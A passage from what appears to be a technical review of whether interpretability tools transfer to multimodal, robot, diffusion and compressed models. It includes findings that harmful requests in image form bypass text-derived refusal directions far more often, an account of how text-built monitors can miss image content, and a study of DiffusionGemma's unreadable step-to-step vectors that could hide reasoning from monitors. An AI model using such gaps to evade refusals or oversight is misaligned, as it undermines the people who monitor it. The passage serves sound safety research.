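| Image encoder, with Gemma-2-2B | Removal: ordinary projector | Removal: VISTA | Replacement: ordinary projector | Replacement: VISTA |
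|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

VISTA worked well with DINOv2 but made steering slightly worse with CLIP, the encoder that LLaVA uses. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to how poorly CLIP's features locate objects. The patch that most strongly activated an object's feature was on the object 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 20% with CLIP. Using ablations, Neo and colleagues found object information near the object in a model that uses CLIP. They and Kravets and colleagues could both be right, because a feature can be most active on a background patch even if the model needs the patches on the object to identify it.

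The dictionary transferred unchanged, but only because the researchers trained the model's projector to suit it. This helps a developer who is building a model much more than an auditor who receives a finished one. A text dictionary also has labels only for concepts that the language model represents in text, so an unusual visual pattern may activate a broader, less precise feature.

### Probes between text, sound and images

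Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, trained probes to recognise five emotions in one modality (text, audio or images) and tested them on the other two. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accuracy on text was 55.8% for probes trained on audio and 56.8% for probes trained on images, where chance is 20%. Transfer beat chance in every direction but was strongest towards text. It was weaker from text to audio or images, which is the direction a developer with a text probe needs.

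The samples in different modalities also came from different sources, which could explain part of the loss. Wang and colleagues checked this by moving probes between two text data sets, which lowered accuracy by 16 points. Changing the modality lowered it by another 26 points. The trained probes therefore transferred only partly, and most of the loss came from the change in modality.

Their steering vectors are a case of method transfer, because they were built from text, speech and images together. Adding the vector for joy at four layers raised the measured probability of joy in the model's answers by 0.55 after text prompts, 0.67 after speech and 0.33 after images. Random vectors had almost no effect. The same method also worked on Phi-4-Multimodal with text prompts, but had no detectable effect on MiniCPM-o-4.5.

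In Qwen2.5-Omni, the best layer for probing was a poor layer for steering. Probes transferred from audio or images to text did best in the last layer, but steering there with the joy vector raised joy by only 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Steering at layer 18 of 28 raised it by 0.15. Wang and colleagues' headline figure is a 26-fold difference, but it compares steering the last layer with steering four layers at once. Comparing single layers is fairer and gives a difference of about sevenfold.

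### When the same request arrives as an image

Refusal is the behaviour for which a failure to transfer matters most. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, took harmful text requests and computed a refusal direction $r$, the average activation for requests the model refused minus the average for those it answered. They then presented the same requests in text and in other forms, and measured the average displacement between the two:

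$$g_{\text{raw}} = \text{mean}\big(h(\text{multimodal}) - h(\text{text})\big), \qquad g = g_{\text{raw}} - \frac{g_{\text{raw}}^\top r}{\|r\|^2}\,r.$$

The second step removes the part along $r$, so $g$ captures the drift that has nothing directly to do with refusal.

The text direction still broadly separated refused from answered requests in every modality. But as requests drifted further along $g$, the two groups overlapped more and the model complied more often. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the model plotted, image requests drifted furthest. Among harmful requests that the model understood, 82–86% of those in image form succeeded across three models, compared with 21–58% of those in audio.

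Subtracting some of the drift made the models refuse more often, although $g$ contains no refusal component. This suggests that the later layers still have a working refusal mechanism, but the displaced activations don't trigger it. Subtracting too much of the drift hurt ordinary performance, presumably because the drift also carries information about the image. Guo and colleagues' full method, ReGap, therefore starts with a small correction and measures how far the activation moves along $r$ in later layers. Activations move farther for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and ReGap uses this to decide how strongly to correct each input.

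ReGap lowered the success rate of image requests from 82% to 17% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 84% to 49% in Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The drift direction came from other requests in the same benchmark. On another image benchmark, the rate in MiniCPM-o-4.5 fell only from 70% to 65%, so a drift direction may not always work on new kinds of image.

The part of the displacement that Guo and colleagues removed from $g$ also matters. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that adding a harmless image to a request shifts activations partly along the text refusal direction, towards compliance, and concluded that defences designed for text partially transfer to vision-language models. The image itself may also have little effect on whether a model refuses, as *Steering to Say No* (2026) found when training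 a refusal method for vision-language models. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites evidence that text and images share safety neurons unevenly, so a list of such neurons made from text could omit some that matter for images.

### What a text-built monitor would miss

Suppose a text probe gives harmful requests an average score of 4 and harmless ones 0, with a threshold of 2. Images could affect it in several ways:

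- *The scores shift.* If harmful images score 1 and harmless ones −3, the monitor misses the typical harmful image, but a new threshold of −1 repairs it.
- *The scores move together.* If the averages are 1.2 and 0.8 and individual scores vary by 1 or more, no threshold works well. The developer has to correct the drift or fit a new probe.
- *The information lies elsewhere.* If the model represents the harmful content of an image along a direction that the text probe ignores, the scores say nothing about it, and only a probe trained on images can help.

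Testing the monitor on the same request twice, once as text and once as an image or recording, would reveal these problems, none of which would show up in tests on more text.

How well a probe works also depends on which tokens it reads. A probe that averages over tokens can miss a small object in an image, just as it can miss a few suspicious words in a long prompt. A probe that reads only the question's tokens relies on attention to have already moved the relevant image information into them, which may not have happened in early layers.

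### Steering a robot with words

*Vision-language-action models* control robots. To build one, developers train a vision-language model to output movements, often by repurposing rarely used vocabulary tokens as *action tokens*. RT-2, an early example, appeared in 2023. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (September 2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues presented what they describe as the first framework for interpreting and steering such models through their internal representations.

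They used a relative of the logit lens that reads weights instead of activations. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how active neuron $i$ is and $w_i$ is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying $w_i$ by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes. In the robot model π0, neurons that promote recognisable groups of words were about as common as in the vision-language model it came from, although π0 outputs only actions. To steer, the team picked neurons related to a word such as "slow" and fixed their activity at a chosen value.

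In simulation, steering the robot model OpenVLA with neurons for "fast" made it move its arm 28% further per step on average than steering it with neurons for "slow". With a real arm and a version of π0, neurons for "low" produced the lowest paths and neurons for "slow" the smallest movements. Neurons for "high" and "fast" made little difference, perhaps because the robot already moved high and fast. Random neurons had little effect, and adding the word itself to the instruction worked less well than steering. However, in the speed test the arm carried out only the unsteered actions, and the team measured how far the steered model would have moved it.

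This is a transfer of method, since Häon and colleagues selected neurons separately in each robot model. They warn that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and that a group labelled "slow" might contain both "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck". The finding from language models that MLP neurons promote recognisable concepts also held in the robot models.

Other methods need more care on robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five robot models in which averaging activations over tokens destroyed information needed for actions. A sparse autoencoder could still reconstruct the averaged activations well, so reconstruction quality, the usual measure, did not reveal the loss. Even an accurate probe may miss the cause of a failure. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that probes could decode over 99% of the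 information that links an instruction to the scene, but traced the robots' failures to the later steps that turn this information into movement.

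## Do the tools work on diffusion models?

A *diffusion model* starts from noise and refines a whole image or passage over many steps, whereas multimodal language models can take in images but write their answers one token at a time. The modern form of image diffusion dates from 2020, and researchers described meaningful directions inside image diffusion models in October 2022. Diffusion on text tokens dates from 2021, but the larger text models discussed here, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, appeared in 2025. The first framework for applying sparse autoencoders to these text models followed in February 2026.

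### Generating by removing noise

To train an image diffusion model, developers mix noise into pictures:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set how much of each the mixture contains at step $t$. The network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from the noisy image, the step and a text prompt. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and at each step removes some of the noise it predicts.

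Many text diffusion models hide tokens instead. Training replaces a random share $t$ of the tokens with a mask symbol and minimises the average of

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{masked}} -\log p(x_0^i \mid x_t),$$

so the model learns to fill in all the gaps at once. When it generates text, every position of the answer starts out masked. At each step the model predicts the missing tokens, keeps some of them and masks the rest again. Attention runs in both directions, so later words can influence earlier ones.

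Each activation $h_{t,\ell,p}$ therefore has a step $t$ as well as a layer $\ell$ and a position $p$. A model with 28 layers that takes 30 steps produces 840 activations for every position. The weights are the same at every step, as in a looped model, but a diffusion model also produces a draft between steps that people can look at.

Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors still attach to a layer in a diffusion model, but tools that explain a single next token need a different output to explain. Image generators have no vocabulary, so researchers usually measure how an intervention changes the finished picture. One common score measures how well the picture matches a caption, and another, LPIPS, measures how different two pictures look.

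### Image generators built on U-Nets

The first widely used diffusion image generators were *U-Nets*, networks that shrink the image to a small grid, process it at this narrowest point (the bottleneck) and enlarge it again. Kwon and colleagues found in 2022 that directions in the bottleneck's activations correspond to meaningful changes in the picture, so these directions closely resemble steering vectors.

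In U-Nets that follow text prompts, *cross-attention* lets each position in the image attend to the words of the prompt. The attention weights for one word across all positions form a heat map. In 2023, Tang and colleagues used these maps to link words to image regions in Stable Diffusion. This is the usual method of reading attention patterns, applied between an image and a text.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a U-Net distilled from the slower SDXL so that it needs only one to four steps. They chose the four of its 11 transformer blocks that most influence the image and trained a dictionary of 5,120 features on what each block adds to the residual stream. The training data came from 1.5 million prompts, each producing a 16-by-16 grid of activations per block.

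All of this data came from one-step generation, yet the dictionaries also reconstructed activations well in the four-step version of SDXL Turbo and throughout the 20 steps of SDXL. The dictionaries therefore transferred both to steps they were not trained on and to a related model. The active features settled quickly and then changed little from one step to the next, so a separate dictionary for each step seems unnecessary here.

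To test the features' effects, Surkov and colleagues generated two images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They moved features from one run into the matching region of the other. In eight of nine kinds of edit, sparse features brought the picture closer to the intended edit than single neurons or whole activations did for the same amount of change to the picture. The exception was deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere instead. Moving whole activations, the simplest method, was still highly effective.

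Steering SDXL itself required one adjustment. At each step, SDXL makes one prediction $c$ with the prompt and another, $u$, without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{prediction} = u + g\,(c - u).$$

If a feature shifts both predictions by $\delta$, the result shifts by only $\delta$. Surkov and colleagues added the feature in the first pass and subtracted it in the second, which shifts the result by $(2g-1)\delta$, or $9\delta$ when $g = 5$. The same edit can therefore have very different effects depending on how the software combines the two passes.

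The four blocks had fairly distinct roles. One early block influenced the composition, a later one handled details, and the next handled colour, texture and style. The bottleneck block's role remained unclear, and interventions there had less effect. This seems to conflict with Kwon and colleagues' finding, but the autoencoder covered only what that block adds, whereas the bottleneck's full activation also contains everything earlier layers added.

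Surkov and colleagues compare these roles with an earlier finding that slower diffusion models determine layout in the early steps, then content, and finally material and style. In SDXL Turbo, a similar order appears across layers instead of steps. The finding partly transferred, but a researcher who looked only across steps would have missed it.

### Diffusion transformers

The *diffusion transformer*, introduced in December 2022, replaces the U-Net with a stack of transformer layers that process image patches. In some respects this made the tools easier to apply, because the network now has a residual stream of constant width, as most language models do. Attention maps also carried over, and Helbling and colleagues published a version for diffusion transformers in February 2025. Surkov and colleagues trained a dictionary on layer 18 of FLUX Schnell, a 2024 transformer, and used it to edit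 images, though they present only examples.

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) steered FLUX successfully despite normalisation problems specific to the model's design, in which text and image tokens share the transformer.

Scaling also mattered in a much larger comparison, *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step. One autoencoder reconstructed its layer almost perfectly, with an explained variance of 0.9997, but used only 1.5% of its features, a problem that measuring reconstruction alone would have missed. Subtracting the average activation before training generally led the autoencoders to use more of their features.

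Xu and colleagues then tested whether a single feature could carry out a requested edit, such as turning a dress red. They described each feature by the 64 image patches that activated it most, and used SigLIP 2, an image-text model like CLIP, to find the feature closest to the request. Searching for "red dress" could return a feature for dresses in general. Subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching gave better results with every dictionary.

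At every step, they added the chosen feature's direction to the patches covering the object. They compared the gain with the gain from using a full activation difference taken from a finished target image.

| Generator | Share of the full difference's gain, average of 15 dictionaries | Best dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint (one step) | 79% | 86% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt (one step) | 69% | 78% |
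| SANA (several steps), with SANA-Sprint's dictionaries | 82% | 86% |

The last row also shows tool transfer. SANA-Sprint was distilled from SANA, and SANA's dictionaries worked about as well on SANA-Sprint as on SANA itself. The percentages somewhat overstate how well steering works, because Xu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each image to maximise the score they report. The main comparison also lacks a random-direction control, so it is unclear how much of the gain would have come from steering in any direction.

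*DifFRACT* (June 2026) extended circuit tracing to diffusion models by building transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLPs, for FLUX.1 [schnell]. The transcoders balanced sparsity and faithfulness about as well as sparse autoencoders do, and they made it possible to trace how one feature influences another. Two of the findings also held in the related model FLUX.1 [dev], but in SD3.5-medium, which is from another family, only the direction of the effects matched.

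These studies used different models and tests, so they don't measure how much the change of backbone reduced the tools' effectiveness. The methods needed new dictionaries and adjustments to scaling, but no new principle. The bigger loss was the map of which SDXL Turbo blocks handle composition and style. A plain stack of transformer layers doesn't have the shrinking and enlarging halves those blocks belong to, so researchers would have to look for composition and style again, layer by layer.

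### Sparse autoencoders on text diffusion models

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models for comparison, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. All the autoencoders had about 16,000 features and were trained on the same text. In a diffusion model, a masked position holds a prediction in progress while a visible one holds a known word, so the team trained separate autoencoders on the two kinds of position.

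They tested the dictionaries by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction and measuring the change in the model's prediction loss. In Qwen this usually raises the loss, because the reconstruction leaves something out. In the shallow layers of both diffusion models, a very sparse reconstruction lowered the loss. A perfectly faithful reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a decrease also means the reconstruction differs from the original activations. In LLaDA the change shrank towards zero as they allowed more active features. The sparse dictionary may be filtering out something that hinders the model, in which case it describes a slightly different model from the one under study.

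To steer the model, Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps. They scored steering as the gain in the intended concept plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, so a loss of fluency lowers the score.

| Layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dream-7B, dictionary from masked positions | Dream-7B, dictionary from visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
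| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream's largest advantage over Qwen is at layer 27, where steering Qwen hardly works. An engineer would steer each model at its best layer, where Dream scores 0.38 and Qwen 0.15. The difference is still clear, plausibly because the steering is applied again each time the diffusion model revises the text.

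Dictionaries trained on the base version of Dream also worked with almost no loss on the instruction-tuned version, except at layer 27. The team trained its Qwen and Dream dictionaries separately, so the comparison between them is evidence that the method transfers. Dream's developers started from an ordinary language model, so it would be worth testing whether a dictionary trained on that model still works after the change to diffusion.

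Wang and colleagues also used the dictionaries to follow features from step to step. When the model filled in its most confident positions first, features in deep layers kept changing at positions whose words were already fixed, because attention in both directions lets new words affect old ones. A probe can therefore give different readings for the same word at different steps, whereas in an ordinary language model the reading stays the same once the model has processed the token.

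### When to steer

Steering a diffusion model equally hard at every step may waste most of the steering. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) measured when topic, sentiment and style features become active in four text diffusion models. In MDLM, a small model with 124 million parameters, the topic features completed half their rise within the first 2% of steps, while the sentiment features took 23%. In LLaDA, sentiment formed mostly in the first eighth of the steps, while topic and style were more spread out. In Dream, all three formed in the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Dream having started as an ordinary language model.

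They divide the process into blocks of steps and steer in proportion to how much of an attribute's features emerges in each block. A simplified calculation explains the benefit. Let $\alpha_t$ be the strength of steering at step $t$, $s_t$ the attribute's sensitivity to it and $c_t$ the damage it does, so that the total effect is $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$ and the total damage is $\tfrac12\sum_t c_t\alpha_t^2$. The best schedule is then

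$$\alpha_t \propto \frac{s_t}{c_t}.$$

Suppose there are eight blocks, all equally easy to damage, and the attribute responds to steering in only one of them. Steering that block alone at strength $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ does as much damage as steering all eight at strength 1, but changes the attribute 2.8 times as much. If the attribute responded equally in every block, steering all of them equally would be best.

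The results below are averages for steering one attribute at a time. Each cell gives a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended attribute, followed by a fluency rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | No steering | Difference-of-means vector | Sparse features, all steps equally | Sparse features, adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2%, 2.32 | 69.9%, 1.34 | 89.5%, 2.06 | 89.1%, 2.15 |
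| SEDD | 33.4%, 2.23 | 97.1%, 2.12 | 97.7%, 2.00 | 89.1%, 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35.1%, 3.56 | 52.8%, 3.41 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 84.8%, 2.97 |
| Dream | 30.8%, 3.75 | 95.5%, 2.96 | 99.5%, 2.05 | 98.8%, 2.21 |

The adaptive schedule made the text more fluent than uniform steering in all four models, but it also reduced control somewhat in SEDD and LLaDA. At equal confidence, it produced better text in 82% of comparisons. The exception was Dream when steered for several attributes, where average fluency was lower with the adaptive schedule (1.34) than with the uniform one (1.69). The ordinary steering vector did well on Dream and SEDD, so the standard method transfers to some diffusion models but not to others.

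Zhou and colleagues also noticed that heavily steered text from LLaDA can score well on perplexity because it is so repetitive. This makes the perplexity term in Wang and colleagues' score less reliable for LLaDA, although perplexity and rated fluency agreed well for Dream.

The timing has to be measured for each model, so the method transfers but the finding that topic forms early does not. Training may matter more than architecture here. MDLM and SEDD share an architecture and training data but were trained with different loss functions, and their features were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08. MDLM's features were closer to those of Dream (0.23), which has a different architecture and 56 times as many parameters but a loss from the same family. This evidence is only suggestive, because SEDD was the only one of the four models with a different kind of loss.

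### What DiffusionGemma passes from step to step

Most text diffusion models produce drafts made of tokens and masks, which people can read. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, also passes along vectors. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, published by a team at the company the same month, examines what these vectors contain.

DiffusionGemma adapts Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, to fill in a *canvas* of 256 tokens at once. The canvas starts as random tokens. At each step the model computes probabilities for every position, keeps tokens where it is confident and replaces the others with new random ones. No choice is final until the last step. The model also gives each position a *self-conditioning vector* for the next step,

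$$S_t = \text{softmax}(\text{logits}/\tau_t)\,W_E,$$

where each row of $W_E$ is the vector for one token and $\tau_t$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the leading tokens. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, the vector is mostly a blend of those two. The visible draft shows at most one of them, so the model can consider alternatives that a reader of the draft would never see.

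The model's opaque serial depth, its longest chain of computation without a readable state, depends on whether people can read these vectors. The team calculated upper bounds for a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

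The last row assumes the maximum of 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third of its value, or nearly ten times Gemma's depth.

The team tested whether the vectors hold more than a few readable guesses by removing everything else from them. One version kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, and another kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. In the example above, "cat" and "dog" would keep their probabilities, and the remaining 0.1 would be spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests with either restriction, so it evidently doesn't need the vectors' fine detail for such tasks, at least on average.

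The surviving tokens might still have carried hidden reasoning, so the team compared them with the finished text of 800 conversations. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a final word no more than ten positions away. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens met this criterion even at the first steps. The criterion is generous, because a token can match the final words at up to 21 positions or any of 50 similar tokens for each, which allows about 1,000 matches. With the top-eight rule, many tokens remained unexplained, especially in late steps, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are probably noise. The team could not rule out that the unexplained tokens carry hidden reasoning, so the 3% version is the stronger evidence for the figure of 1.1.

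In a separate test, a monitor that read only the model's written output could infer facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour roughly as well as about Gemma 4's. But most of DiffusionGemma's answers spanned many canvases, which it writes one after another, much as an ordinary language model writes tokens. The test is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning within a single canvas.

### Reasoning out of order

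Being able to read the model's states isn't enough to explain how it arrives at an answer, because any word in the canvas can influence any other. The team therefore followed individual answers step by step.

DiffusionGemma often settles the length of a reply before its content. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it began in the first step by marking every position after the 55th as empty, and the finished reply had 50 tokens. When it wrote a Python function, it produced the central loop before the variables the loop uses, which come earlier in the code.

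The model can also revise an answer after writing out its reasoning. The team asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told the model to give the answer before its reasoning. At step 4 its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. The team counts 9 as an error, though it would be right if 400 were included. In other cases the model committed to an early answer and could not change it.

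Before step 4, the model gave similar probabilities to a one-digit and a two-digit answer to this question. Each answer would put the words after it in slightly different places, and the draft mixed both versions. The team calls this *sequence smearing*. They found the model using it only to work out spacing, but a future model might keep two different lines of argument in one draft, which would be hard for a monitor to separate.

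In one case, the team gave the model a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some successful runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms and only then replaced it with "Gold". The finished answer therefore did not show the digit on which the later terms depended.

These are individual examples, and the team does not know how often such behaviour occurs. The team mainly read the model's predictions at each step, which shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. Activation patching between steps could test for causation, and the team lists it among the standard tools that researchers have yet to try on DiffusionGemma. The others include natural-language autoencoders for the vectors between steps, circuit analysis of smearing, and a search for components that specialise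 in early or late steps.

The logit lens worked poorly on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers. The team does not know why and suggests trying a tuned lens. The problem may not affect all text diffusion models, since Zhou and colleagues used a version of the logit lens on their four models to help choose which layers to study. Most of DiffusionGemma is a standard transformer, and the team expects many of the other tools to work on it directly.

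The team warns that future models may not be as readable. The formula for $S_t$ builds each vector out of word vectors, which pushes the information towards words. A model that passed its raw activations to the next step would not have this constraint. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result could also teach a model to use the vectors in less readable ways, and a larger canvas would leave room for more reasoning before any text is final. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* therefore recommends that developers repeat these tests on each new model of this kind.

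## Do findings hold for quantized, pruned and distilled versions?

Even a tool built for one model may run on an altered copy of it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits, so companies often serve a compressed version while researchers study the original. Eight-bit methods for large language models date from 2022 and the popular 4-bit format NF4 from 2023. The studies of interpretability tools discussed here came later, in 2025 and 2026.

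### Three ways to make a model cheaper

*Quantization* stores each weight, and sometimes each activation, with fewer bits. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, uses the simplest method, which rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of a scale $s$. With $b$ bits,

$$\hat{w}_i = s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1} - 1}.$$

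Suppose an MLP neuron adds the vector $w = (0.70, -0.26, 0.12, 0.04)$ to the residual stream, and these four weights share a scale $s$. With 4 bits, $s = 0.70/7 = 0.1$. Dividing by $s$ gives $(7, -2.6, 1.2, 0.4)$, which rounds to $(7, -3, 1, 0)$, so the stored vector is $\hat{w} = (0.7, -0.3, 0.1, 0)$. Before quantization, the neuron added $p^\top w = 0.30$ to the output of a probe with direction $p = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. It now adds 0.25, a loss of 17%. With 8 bits, it would add 0.3004. A probe that reads only the fourth coordinate would lose the neuron's contribution completely at 4 bits, because that weight rounds to 0.

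*Pruning* sets weights to zero or removes whole neurons, heads or layers. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a method from 2023, scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, so it can keep a small weight that receives large inputs.

*Distillation* trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be smaller or have a different architecture.

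The evidence only loosely supports the expected order, in which quantization preserves the most of the original computation because every part stays in place, and distillation preserves the least because the student has no access to the teacher's internal workings. The amount of compression matters as much as the type, and a distilled student may keep a great deal if its training started from an existing model.

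### Rounding to 8 and 4 bits

Simple counts suggest that quantization changes little. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted "dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to predictions changed more. It fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B at 4 bits, but rose in Phi-2. Such counts could stay the same even if the neurons being counted were different ones, so they are weak evidence that a tool for a particular neuron still applies.

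Duan took sparse autoencoders trained on two full-precision models and fed them activations from quantized versions of those models, using the same text for both. A feature "survived" if its activity before and after quantization had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features that survived | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features that survived | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
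|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | +1% | 99% | +3% |
| 7 | 86% | +2% | 81% | −6% |
| 6 | 62% | +15% | 51% | +4% |
| 5 | 38% | +71% | 28% | +18% |
| 4 | 15% | +371% | 12% | +46% |

The dictionaries transferred almost unchanged at 8 bits, but at 4 bits most of their features no longer tracked the same thing. Duan stresses the result for Gemma at 7 bits, where perplexity improved although 19% of features were lost. That improvement is suspicious because the unrounded Gemma's perplexity was high for a model of its size, at 459 in this test and 46 in a second test with longer contexts. Perplexity may therefore be a poor guide to quality here.

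The measured damage also depends on the cutoff. On Pythia at 6 bits, lowering it to 0.8 raises survival from 62% to 80%. Most of the features that failed were degraded rather than lost, and none of Gemma's fell below a correlation of 0.5 at 6 bits. Features that never activate strongly were the most fragile, like the smallest weight in the example above. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

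Steering vectors hold up much better. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for sentiment and answer length in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, separately at each precision. The cosine similarity between a model's full-precision and quantized vectors was 0.989–0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945–0.990 at 4 bits, where the largest angle between them was only 19°. For the same change in sentiment, steering at 8 bits reduced maths accuracy by about as much as it did at full precision, while the 4-bit result was inconclusive.

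Each version got its own vector, so that experiment shows that the method transfers. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) also took steering tools fitted at full precision and reused them on quantized models. Quantization shifted the models' average activations by 2–3% of their length at 8 bits and 7–11% at 4 bits, and steering against toxic text still worked at both. The study found no clear loss from reuse. Its confidence intervals put any extra toxicity at no more than 14% of the toxicity that remains after ordinary difference-of-means steering.

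Two differences may explain why steering survived 4-bit quantization when most of Duan's features did not. First, a steering vector is an average over many texts, which cancels much of the error that rounding causes on any one token, whereas Duan compared features token by token. Second, both steering studies used NF4, whose 16 levels suit the usual distribution of weights, while Duan used evenly spaced levels. These results don't show which difference matters more, but running Duan's test on an NF4 model would help to settle it.

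Quantization can also change the model more than steering does. Without steering, Mistral-7B solved 54.5% of maths problems at full precision and 36.5% at 4 bits. The other three models lost at most about five points. So a finding about how Mistral does arithmetic would need to be checked on the 4-bit version, even if every steering vector still worked.

Models' written explanations of their own answers degraded less. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three quantization methods on six models and found that explanation quality fell by up to 4.4%. No method was consistently best across task performance, explanation quality and faithfulness to the model's workings.

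Rounding adds noise to a model's computation and, at some point, breaks it. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) distinguishes these two failures in models recalling facts. In the first, the components still work but with less precise information. In the second, the components malfunction, and their lost function has to be rebuilt because compensating for the error is not enough. Retraining a probe might make it work again after the first kind of failure, but after the second, the information it detects may be gone.

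### Dictionaries and circuits after pruning

Sparse autoencoders trained on the original model can also work on a moderately pruned version. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda and compared the original autoencoders with ones retrained on the pruned models. The original autoencoders performed only slightly worse overall. On attention outputs in one Gemma layer, they preserved the model's predictions slightly better, scoring 0.852 against 0.824, where 1 is perfect.

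However, a dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations well even when the model no longer works. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied the official dictionary for Gemma 3 1B to a version of the model with half its weights removed by Wanda. The share of variation that the dictionary missed rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, but the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text. The same pruning did far less damage to Llama 3.2 1B, whose perplexity rose from 18 to 53, so there is no single level of sparsity at which tools stop being useful.

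Borobia and colleagues also retrained dictionaries on the pruned models and compared their features with those of the original dictionaries. For Llama at 50% sparsity, 71% of features matched. This figure probably overstates how many features survived pruning, because it most likely depends on both dictionaries having started from the same random seed. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds shared only 1–4% of their features.

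Pruning and quantization tend to damage the same features. Duan pruned 16% of Gemma-2-2B's weights, which raised perplexity about as much as rounding to 6 bits did. After pruning, 39% of features survived, compared with 51% after rounding. Pruning damaged nearly every feature that rounding did, and the overlap between the two damaged sets was 0.79, close to the maximum possible for sets of these sizes. Pruning was therefore somewhat worse for the dictionary at similar perplexity, which is consistent with the expected order. But rounding to 4 bits was far worse than pruning 16% of the weights.

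Both studies found that frequently active features are more fragile than rare ones. After magnitude pruning of 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features still had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. The survival of rare features could help with monitoring for rare behaviour, although when Borobia and colleagues switched features off one at a time, those that had survived pruning affected the model's output no more than those that had not.

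Circuits can fail in a way that a list of their components does not reveal. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) pruned GPT-2 and examined the 26 attention heads it uses to complete sentences about Mary and John.

| Version of GPT-2 | State of the circuit | Correct name preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All 26 heads | 94.8% | 11.5 |
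| 30% of heads removed | 16 heads left | 51.4% | 23.4 |
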